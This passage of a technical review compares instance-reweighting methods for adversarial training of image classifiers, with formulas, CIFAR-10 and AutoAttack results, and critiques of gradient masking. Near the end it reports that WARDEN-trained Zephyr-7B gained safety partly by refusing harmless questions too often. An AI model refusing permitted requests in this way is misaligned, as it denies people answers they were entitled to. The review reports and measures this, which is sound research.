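The weight is one half when the margin equals $\beta$, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls as the margin grows. For each batch, the algorithm runs ten PGD steps on every image, computes the margins and converts them into weights. It then rescales the weights to average 1, multiplies each image's loss by its weight and updates the network. All weights stay at 1 during a 74-epoch burn-in period, which ends when the learning rate first drops.

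There are two main versions. MAIL-AT weights the ordinary loss on adversarial examples. MAIL-TRADES weights only the part of the TRADES loss that compares the network's predictions for the altered and original images:

$$-\sum_i\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+c\sum_i\omega_i\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x_i')\,\|\,p(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the altered image, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two predictions differ, and $c$ is 5. Every natural image keeps its full weight in the first sum.

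The two versions also differ in their settings, with $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$ for MAIL-AT and $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$ for MAIL-TRADES. The table gives the weights before rescaling.

| Margin | MAIL-AT weight | MAIL-TRADES weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −0.8 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The last image counts about 2,800 times as much as the first in MAIL-AT, but only 2.3 times as much in MAIL-TRADES. Over the full range of margins, the ratio could exceed three million in MAIL-AT but can't exceed 7.4 in MAIL-TRADES. MAIL-AT concentrates its weight on images that the network gets badly wrong under attack and gives little to an adversarial example exactly on the decision boundary, which doesn't fit well with the stated aim of emphasising images near the boundary.

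### How much the margins repaired

Wang and colleagues trained each method five times on CIFAR-10, using the adversarial margin for MAIL. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, PGD-100 | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, natural | WRN-32-10, PGD-100 | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 44.90 | 87.80 | 49.43 | 48.46 |
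| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 33.35 | 86.30 | 58.74 | 40.30 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 44.22 | 84.83 | 58.86 | 47.10 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 48.10 | 86.36 | 54.88 | 53.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 50.60 | 84.00 | 57.40 | 53.90 |

MAIL-AT recovered most of the accuracy GAIRAT had lost under AutoAttack, 94% of it on ResNet-18 and 83% on WRN-32-10, but it did not beat standard AT on either network. PGD still overestimated its robustness. Its accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, while the drop for standard AT was four points or less.

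MAIL-TRADES improved on TRADES, its unweighted counterpart, by 2.5 points on ResNet-18 but by only 0.5 on WRN-32-10, where the spread between runs was 0.2 to 0.4 points. Its natural accuracy was more than two points lower on both networks. On other datasets, MAIL-TRADES beat TRADES by 3.4 points under AutoAttack on SVHN but trailed it by 0.1 on the 100-class CIFAR-100.

Another experiment compared $\kappa$ and the margins using the same base loss for both. With TRADES on ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.40% with weights from $\kappa$ and 50.60% with weights from the adversarial margin. The margin weights also beat unweighted TRADES. With MART, another variant of adversarial training, the figures were 46.00% and 47.20%, both below the 48.40% of unweighted MART. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the measure, because the $\kappa$ versions also used GAIRAT's steeper weight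 formula.

The coarseness of $\kappa$ is probably not the main reason for GAIRAT's failure. Wang and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a step function that allowed only two weights, 0.2 and 0.8. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.30%, almost the same as with continuous weights, so two values were enough as long as neither was close to zero.

The milder weights may also explain part of why MAIL-TRADES compared better with equal weighting than MAIL-AT did. This is an inference, since the two methods also use different base losses, and the choice of loss clearly matters. Generating the training examples with the attack that TRADES uses, instead of ordinary PGD, lowered MAIL-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.22% to 32.10% but raised MAIL-TRADES's from 49.90% to 50.60%. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that applying GAIRAT's weights to the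 term in MART that compares predictions had little effect, which suggests that the placement of the weights matters too. Testing MAIL-AT with the milder settings would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Learning the weights

Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, accept that vulnerable images should count more but reject fixed weight formulas. Their method, BiLAW (bilevel learnable adversarial reweighting), trains a small second network to set the weights. All three work at the University of California San Diego, and none co-wrote GAIRAT or MAIL.

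They also object to using only the strongest rival class. When they attacked trained networks, the class that an altered image ended up in was often not the one with the second-highest probability for the original image. This happened more often in more robust networks. BiLAW therefore uses the margin against every class $j$:

$$\Delta^{(j)}=p_y(x)-p_j(x)$$

For CIFAR-10, this gives ten numbers, including a zero for the correct class. The weighting network has one hidden layer of 128 units and turns these numbers into a single weight.

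Training alternates between the two networks in three steps:

1. The algorithm makes a trial update of the classifier using the current weights.
2. It measures the trial classifier's loss on attacked images from a separate validation set and adjusts the weighting network to reduce that loss.
3. It returns to the original classifier and updates it with the new weights.

An image's weight rises if learning from it also reduces the loss on the validation images, and falls if learning from it increases that loss. The learned weights correlate with MAIL's, whereas GAIRAT's weights cluster at the two extremes.

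On WRN-32-10, BiLAW reached 51.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for standard AT. With the TRADES loss, it reached 53.6%, compared with 52.1% for TRADES. BiLAW thus beat standard AT where MAIL-AT had not, but this evidence has two weaknesses. Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. They also used held-out images to decide when to stop training BiLAW, but describe no held-out set for the other methods. If the other methods were trained to the end, robust overfitting could explain some of BiLAW's lead.

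The gain in natural accuracy is also uncertain. In the main comparison, BiLAW-TRADES scored 87.1% on natural images and TRADES scored 83.1%. In the appendix, TRADES scored 86.9% after the weight on its term comparing natural and adversarial predictions was lowered from the original 6 to 5, which removed nearly all of BiLAW's advantage. With this setting, TRADES scored 52.0% under AutoAttack.

It is unclear whether BiLAW's weighting network needs the margins of all classes, since using only the loss on the adversarial example worked nearly as well. Accuracy under PGD was 57.4% with all the margins, 56.9% with the loss alone, and 54.6% with the single margin. BiLAW is also slow to train, taking 104 hours on one graphics card. Using a faster, one-step attack to update the weighting network reduced this to about 40 hours and lowered PGD accuracy by only 0.3 points.

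Holtz and colleagues also compared BiLAW with an earlier margin method from *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which proposed weights that fall exponentially with the same single margin that MAIL uses. That paper appeared in the same month as GAIRAT and came from a different group, so weighting by margins has an independent origin. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues wanted to protect against attackers who concentrate on the most vulnerable images, rather than to achieve good average accuracy. In Holtz and colleagues' test on WRN-32-10, the earlier method reached 40.6% under AutoAttack, well below standard AT.

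### Weighting by natural vulnerability

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, by four researchers at Iowa State University with no part in GAIRAT or MAIL, introduced VIR in 2023. Its developers share GAIRAT's concern that training neglects vulnerable images, and they keep its burn-in period. Like Wang and colleagues, they prefer continuous probabilities to step counts, but they object that MAIL's adversarial margin ignores how vulnerable the image was before the attack. (MAIL's natural margin does use that information, and with standard AT it worked about as well as the adversarial one.)

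VIR's weight is

$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\cdot\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)+\beta$$

The first factor is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the natural image. The second is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. The constant $\beta$ is a floor that keeps every image in training.

Suppose an attack changes the model's predictions on two images equally, with a divergence of 0.5, but the correct class had a probability of 0.3 for one image and 0.9 for the other before the attack. In VIR-AT, where $\alpha=7$, $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=0.007$, the weights are 0.181 and 0.007, a ratio of 24. In VIR-TRADES, where $\alpha=8$, $\gamma=3$ and $\beta=1.6$, they are 3.23 and 1.87, a ratio of 1.7. As in MAIL, the TRADES version weights examples much more equally.

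The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. TinyImageNet is a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and network | Standard AT | VIR-AT | TRADES | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.92 | 48.21 | 48.32 | 51.03 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.90 | 51.94 | 53.09 | 54.55 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94 | 45.91 | 45.64 | 50.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.75 | 24.73 | 24.83 | 26.25 |
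| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06 | 18.42 | 16.81 | 18.68 |

Under AutoAttack, VIR-AT is as robust as standard AT, so its weights don't reduce robustness as GAIRAT's do, but they don't improve it either. Under PGD-100, it still appears nearly five points better than standard AT on ResNet-18. It also beats MAIL-AT by four to five points on CIFAR-10, but that comparison is unreliable because VIR's developers probably copied the MAIL-AT figures from Wang and colleagues' paper. The figures match to the last digit, even those listed for WRN-34-10, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The standard AT that VIR's developers trained is about three points more robust than Wang and colleagues', so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

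VIR-TRADES beats TRADES on all four datasets, but unequal weighting may not be the only reason. The algorithm does not rescale its weights to average 1, so the minimum weight of 1.6 strengthens the comparison term for every image. On ResNet-18, VIR-TRADES multiplies that term by at least 8, compared with 4 for the unweighted TRADES baseline. A stronger comparison term generally increases robustness but lowers natural accuracy, and VIR-TRADES did lose 1.5 points of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fair test would give the comparison term in TRADES the same average strength.

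In the VIR-AT ablation, weighting examples only by natural vulnerability raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 51.58% to 54.50% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.92% to 45.48%, the same pattern as in GAIRAT and MAIL-AT. Weighting only by the change in prediction left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged, at 47.95%. Combining both factors gave 47.32%, and adding a minimum weight for every image raised this to 48.21%. Much as in LRAT, keeping some weight on every image helped more than refining the measure of vulnerability.

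### Margins beyond the loss

Later researchers have used vulnerability to decide how strongly to attack an image, or whether to attack it at all. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, who all worked on VIR, use it to set each image's perturbation bound in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024). Their method returns to the question of attack strength, which FAT also addressed.

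Two other methods use margins to save computation. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* filters the training data with a margin-based measure and reports up to 76% greater efficiency than earlier fast methods. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only part of each batch, choosing images with probability proportional to $1/(|m|+\epsilon)$, where $m$ is the logit margin and $\epsilon$ here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the formula ignores the margin's sign, it favours images close to the decision boundary on either side. An image that the network gets badly wrong is therefore unlikely to be selected, whereas MAIL would give it the highest weight.

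An AI system has also produced a margin-weighted design. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve machine learning methods, includes an adversarial training method written by an agent running GPT-5.4. It weights examples by

$$0.35+0.65\cdot\max\left(1-p_y,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(-m)\right)$$

where $m$ is again the logit margin. The formula resembles MAIL's sigmoid with a floor added, and no example can count more than about three times as much as another. The resemblance alone does not show that the agent drew on MAIL.

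## Computing the weights by optimisation and changing the loss

GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR use weight formulas designed by hand. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that such formulas are heuristic, and instead derive weights from an optimisation problem. Other researchers still focused on vulnerable examples but changed the loss, because they found that larger weights do little to make those examples safer.

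### Weights from a worst-case objective

DONE, the method of Sow and colleagues, adds a second imaginary opponent to adversarial training. The usual opponent alters the images, and the new one chooses the weights that make the total loss as large as possible. The network then minimises the result:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\ell_i-r\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\log(Mw_i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\ell_i$ is the loss on the adversarial version of image $i$, and $M$ is the number of images. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The last term is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights, and $r$ sets how heavily it counts. Without this penalty, all the weight would go to the image with the highest loss, which makes training unstable.

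The inner problem has an exact solution:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/r)}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/r)}$$

Suppose three images have losses of 0.5, 1 and 2. With $r=1$, their weights are about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. With $r=10$, they are about 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, which is close to the equal weights of standard AT. With $r=0.1$, the last image gets almost all the weight.

This derivation makes the formula optimal for the chosen objective, but it doesn't show that the objective is the right one. A different penalty would give different weights, and the developer still has to choose $r$. Sow and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, their algorithm converges to a point where the gradient is small, but the proof doesn't cover the network's accuracy on new images.

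DONE also conflicts with GAIRAT's argument that the loss is a poor guide to importance, because DONE's weights depend on the loss alone. A small $r$ can turn slight differences in loss into large differences in weight, but it cannot correct the order if the loss ranks the examples wrongly. The experiments do not settle the disagreement, because DONE's updates also account for how the attack would respond to a change in the network, and its three versions use different attack steps.

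The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The "weakest classes" are the three that PGD breaks most often.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD-20, weakest classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 82.10 | 49.29 | 28.35 | 45.22 |
| FAT | 86.21 | 46.59 | 27.12 | 43.71 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 37.45 | 41.10 |
| MAIL | 83.47 | 55.12 | 37.30 | 44.08 |
| DONE, plain gradient steps | 82.91 | 57.65 | 40.13 | 45.58 |
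| DONE, PGD steps | 81.68 | 58.71 | 40.27 | 44.41 |
| DONE, Adam steps | 82.25 | 58.51 | 40.36 | 44.20 |

Under AutoAttack, the best version of DONE leads standard AT by 0.4 points, and the other two trail it by about one point. PGD overrates DONE roughly as much as it overrates GAIRAT. DONE's accuracy drops by 12 to 14 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, while that of standard AT drops by four. This casts doubt on the gain of about 12 points for the weakest classes, which Sow and colleagues measured only with PGD. (The GAIRAT row is itself doubtful. Its natural and PGD figures match those in the MAIL paper to the last digit, although that paper used 100 attack steps.)

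The results on SVHN are better. The two versions tested reached 48.32% and 49.13% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.27% for standard AT. On an unbalanced CIFAR-10, the version with plain gradient steps raised PGD accuracy on the weakest classes from 6.25% to 17.19%, but raised overall AutoAttack accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### What weights do to logit margins

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, give the most direct explanation of why GAIRAT and MAIL fail under AutoAttack. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, they measured the logit margin of every CIFAR-10 training image under attack. This margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so a negative value means a wrong prediction.

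With standard AT, the margins formed two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images near zero. With GAIRAT, MAIL and similar methods, the margins formed a single sharp peak near zero. The weights had reduced the margins of easy images without enlarging those of difficult ones. This fits the logit-scaling results, which suggested that GAIRAT's logits were close together.

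The risk from a small margin depends on how fast the logits change with the input. Doubling every logit doubles the margin, but it also doubles that rate, so the network is no more robust. Kanai and colleagues therefore used the network's gradients to estimate how many images had margins too small for its sensitivity. Most of the weighting methods had a larger share of such images than standard AT. The estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, because the gradients describe the network only at the images themselves.

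Their remedy is the one-vs-the-rest (OVR) loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}=-z_y+\sum_k\log(1+e^{z_k}),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $y$ is the correct class, and $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. OVR also pushes the correct logit above zero and every other logit below zero, and the OVR loss is never smaller than cross-entropy.

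The full method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), applies OVR to the images in each batch with the smallest logit margins and cross-entropy to the rest. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it applies OVR to 40% of each batch, with a weight of 0.4. Applying OVR to more images enlarged the training margins further but worsened overfitting, and accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at 40%. So singling out vulnerable images, as GAIRAT does, still helped after the loss was changed.

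### The theorem on doubled margins

Kanai and colleagues support the switch with a theorem about a simplified model with one example and no network. Its logits start at zero and move freely down the gradient of the loss, which has a fixed weight $w$.

With cross-entropy, $K$ classes and weight $w$, a large margin $m$ grows at a rate of about $wKe^{-m}$, so after a long time $t$ it is close to $\log(Kwt)$. Because the weight is inside the logarithm, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 to the margin. With OVR, the correct logit rises to about $\log(wt)$ while the others fall to about $-\log(wt)$, so the margin is about $2\log(wt)$. The ratio of the two margins therefore tends to 2, whatever the weights.

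The approach to this limit can be slow. Suppose there are ten classes, OVR has a weight of 0.4 and cross-entropy has a weight of 1. The theorem's exact formulas then give these margins:

| Time $t$ | OVR margin | Cross-entropy margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

The model also leaves out the competition between examples for a network's limited capacity, which was GAIRAT's reason for using weights. Its prediction was still fairly accurate in practice. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with equal weights, the OVR margin was 1.87 times the cross-entropy margin, and on other datasets the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

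Larger margins do not prove greater robustness, so the AutoAttack results matter more. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. TSOVR combines SOVR with TRADES, and EWAT is an entropy-based weighting method.

| Data and network | Standard AT | GAIRAT | MAIL | EWAT | SOVR | TRADES | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
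| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6 | 37.6 | 41.2 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 |

SOVR beats standard AT in all four settings, by between 0.6 and 2.9 points. None of the GAIRAT or MAIL results here comes close to beating standard AT. SOVR's lead over TRADES is smaller, and it trails TRADES on SVHN. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GAIRAT and MAIL. Kanai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, which is a poor criterion for methods whose robustness PGD accuracy overstates, and their figure for MAIL on ResNet-18 is almost five points below the one its developers reported.

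### Entropy weights and stronger regularisation

In 2021, Minseon Kim and colleagues presented EWAT (entropy-weighted adversarial training), which keeps the cross-entropy loss and gives more weight to images whose predictions have high entropy, meaning that the network spreads its probability over many classes. They had traced the weakness of GAIRAT and MART to such uncertain predictions. In the NTT tests, EWAT avoided GAIRAT's collapse but clearly beat standard AT only on SVHN. Kanai and colleagues argue that entropy is less closely related to robustness than the logit margin is.

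ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation) leaves the ordinary loss unweighted and applies its weights to the TRADES comparison term. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, define the loss for one image as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{LS}}(f(x),y)+2\lambda\,\bigl(1-p_y(x')\bigr)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

The first term is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the comparison. The factor $2(1-p_y(x'))$ is 1.6 when the correct class has a probability of 0.2 on the altered image $x'$, and 0.2 when the probability is 0.9, a ratio of 8 to 1. The first term keeps every image in training.

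Yang and colleagues derive this loss from an upper bound on the adversarial risk. The bound is the natural error plus the probability that an attack both changes the prediction and leaves the correct class with a probability below one half. To make the bound trainable, they replace its yes-or-no conditions with smooth functions. The KL term is not an upper bound on the error it replaces, so the final loss no longer bounds the risk, as they acknowledge.

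On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, ARoW reached 87.65% natural accuracy and 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. The gain in robustness depended on averaging the network's parameters over the later epochs. Without it, ARoW scored 52.95% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 53.16%, although ARoW kept its two-point lead in natural accuracy.

Another of their experiments weakens the case for favouring vulnerable images. A variant called CoW follows nearly the opposite rule, strengthening the comparison term for images that the network classifies confidently before the attack. Under the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks, CoW scored 54.79%, compared with 55.17% for ARoW, and it had the higher natural accuracy, at 88.53%.

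Yang and colleagues also combined ARoW with FAT's early-stopped attack. On ResNet-18, this gave 86.21% natural accuracy and 50.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lowering $\lambda$ to 2.5 in ordinary ARoW gave 85.30% and 49.66%, so early stopping may offer a slightly better tradeoff between natural accuracy and robustness than weakening the comparison term.

### Gradient masking, attack by attack

The ARoW appendix contains some of the clearest evidence of gradient masking in GAIRAT. Yang and colleagues ran PGD and each component of AutoAttack separately on WRN-34-10 networks. APGD is PGD with an automatically adjusted step size. APGD-DLR replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't change the loss. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square tries random changes without using gradients.

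| Attack | GAIRAT accuracy (%) | ARoW accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.27 | 58.38 |
| APGD | 63.14 | 56.07 |
| APGD-DLR | 46.48 | 55.17 |
| FAB | 49.35 | 56.69 |
| Square | 55.19 | 63.50 |

Changing only the loss inside APGD lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by almost 17 points, but ARoW's by less than one. Square doesn't use gradients, so it should lower accuracy less than PGD, which does. This holds for ARoW, but Square lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by 12 points more than PGD. Yang and colleagues define gradient masking as a gradient close to zero, but a gradient that pointed in a poor direction would produce the same results, and the logit-scaling tests suggest that this is the cause.

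### Parallel work in 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers use unequal weights but don't cite FAT, GAIRAT, MAIL or DONE, and are best seen as parallel work. Two of them are about adversarial distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the predictions of a larger, robust "teacher".

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, published in June, try to protect the classes that attacks break most easily. They compare two ways of doing so. After each epoch, they calculate how far the student's adversarial loss $R_k$ on class $k$ lies from the average $\bar{R}$ over all classes, and use it to update a weight $w_k$ or a temperature $\tau_k$:

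$$D_k=\frac{R_k-\bar{R}}{\max_j|R_j-\bar{R}|},\qquad w_k\leftarrow w_k+0.05\,D_k,\qquad \tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-0.1\,D_k$$

Raising the weight makes a difficult class count for more. Lowering the temperature for that class makes the teacher's probabilities sharper as targets for the student, while easy classes get softer ones. The main method, ABSLD, uses only the temperatures.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ABSLD raised AutoAttack accuracy on the worst class from 25.50% to 31.00%, while average accuracy fell from 51.25% to 50.25%. Adding the class weights raised the worst-class figure only to 31.80%, or eight more images out of 1,000. Fair-RSLAD, which reweights classes on the same base, scored 25.40% on the worst class. According to Zhao and colleagues, its family of methods sets class weights by the least number of PGD steps, which is GAIRAT's $\kappa$ applied to classes.

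*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, December 2025) weights individual images. Lee and Chung noticed that a very robust teacher can produce a weak student. With an existing distillation method, a teacher that scored 73.71% under AutoAttack produced a student that scored 44.07%, while a teacher that scored 56.94% produced one that scored 52.21%. The stronger teacher stayed confident on most of the images that fooled the student, and this was associated with severe overfitting in the student.

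Their method, SAAD, therefore weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's adversarial example:

$$w_i=-\sum_k p^{T}_k(x_i')\log p^{T}_k(x_i')$$

$p^T_k$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$. With ten classes, a teacher that gives one class 0.99 and divides the rest evenly produces a weight of 0.08. If the top probability is 0.5 and the rest is again divided evenly, the weight is 1.79, about 23 times as much. SAAD therefore gives more weight to images whose attacks make the teacher uncertain, and not only the network being trained.

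SAAD raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.94% to 50.34% with the strongest teacher, but only from 52.55% to 52.69% with a better-matched teacher. Choosing a suitable teacher therefore helped more than choosing the weights. SAAD's gains do not appear to come from gradient masking, since its accuracy with the strongest teacher was only three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

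Both distillation papers cite a 2021 distillation method that Jingfeng Zhang co-wrote, which links them to the original group but not to FAT or GAIRAT.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, published in May, apply reweighting to language models. The first author is Yiwei Zhang of Purdue University. The attacks alter the numerical vectors that represent a prompt's words, and training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests despite these changes. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attack alone and weights each example by

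$$w_i\propto\exp\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\lambda+c}\right)$$

This is DONE's formula with $r=\lambda+c$, where $c$ is a constant. DONE keeps $r$ fixed, but WARDEN adjusts $\lambda$ during training, subject to a limit on how far the weights may move from equality. Both methods start from distributionally robust optimisation, an older field that studies worst-case weightings of data. This shared starting point explains the match without any direct influence between them.

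Adding WARDEN to the training method CAPO reduced the average success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 44.12% to 20.63%, with little change in general ability. Holding $\lambda$ at 5 gave a success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. On Zephyr-7B, the success rate fell from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the score on harmless questions fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so the model gained much of that safety by refusing too often. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, which makes small differences unreliable. The closest link to the original group is a 2024 paper on weighting individual pixels, which Jingfeng Zhang also co-authored and which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues list among the most closely related work.

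### Reweighting and the leading AutoAttack scores

The methods that cite FAT and GAIRAT use them in different ways. Sow and colleagues start from GAIRAT's weighted loss. Kanai and colleagues treat GAIRAT mainly as a warning, and Yang and colleagues use it as a baseline and FAT as an optional component.

The leading AutoAttack results come more from scale and data. The strongest RobustBench model on Lee and Chung's list, as of February 2026, scores 73.71% on CIFAR-10, 14 points above GAIR-RST. It has 366 million parameters and comes from a 2024 study of scaling laws by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues. Factors other than size also matter, because three other models on the list share one architecture with 267 million parameters but score between 64.20% and 70.69%. The best of those three comes from a 2023 study by Zekai Wang and colleagues, which used images generated by improved diffusion models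 for adversarial training.

Tests suggest that reweighting can still help a little when models are trained with extra data. Kanai and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with a million generated images and obtained 59.3% with standard AT and 60.9% with SOVR. Without those images, standard AT reached only 51.9% on the larger WRN-34-10. When Yang and colleagues added 500,000 real images, ARoW scored 60.91% on WRN-28-10, compared with 60.57% for a TRADES-based method that weights all images equally.
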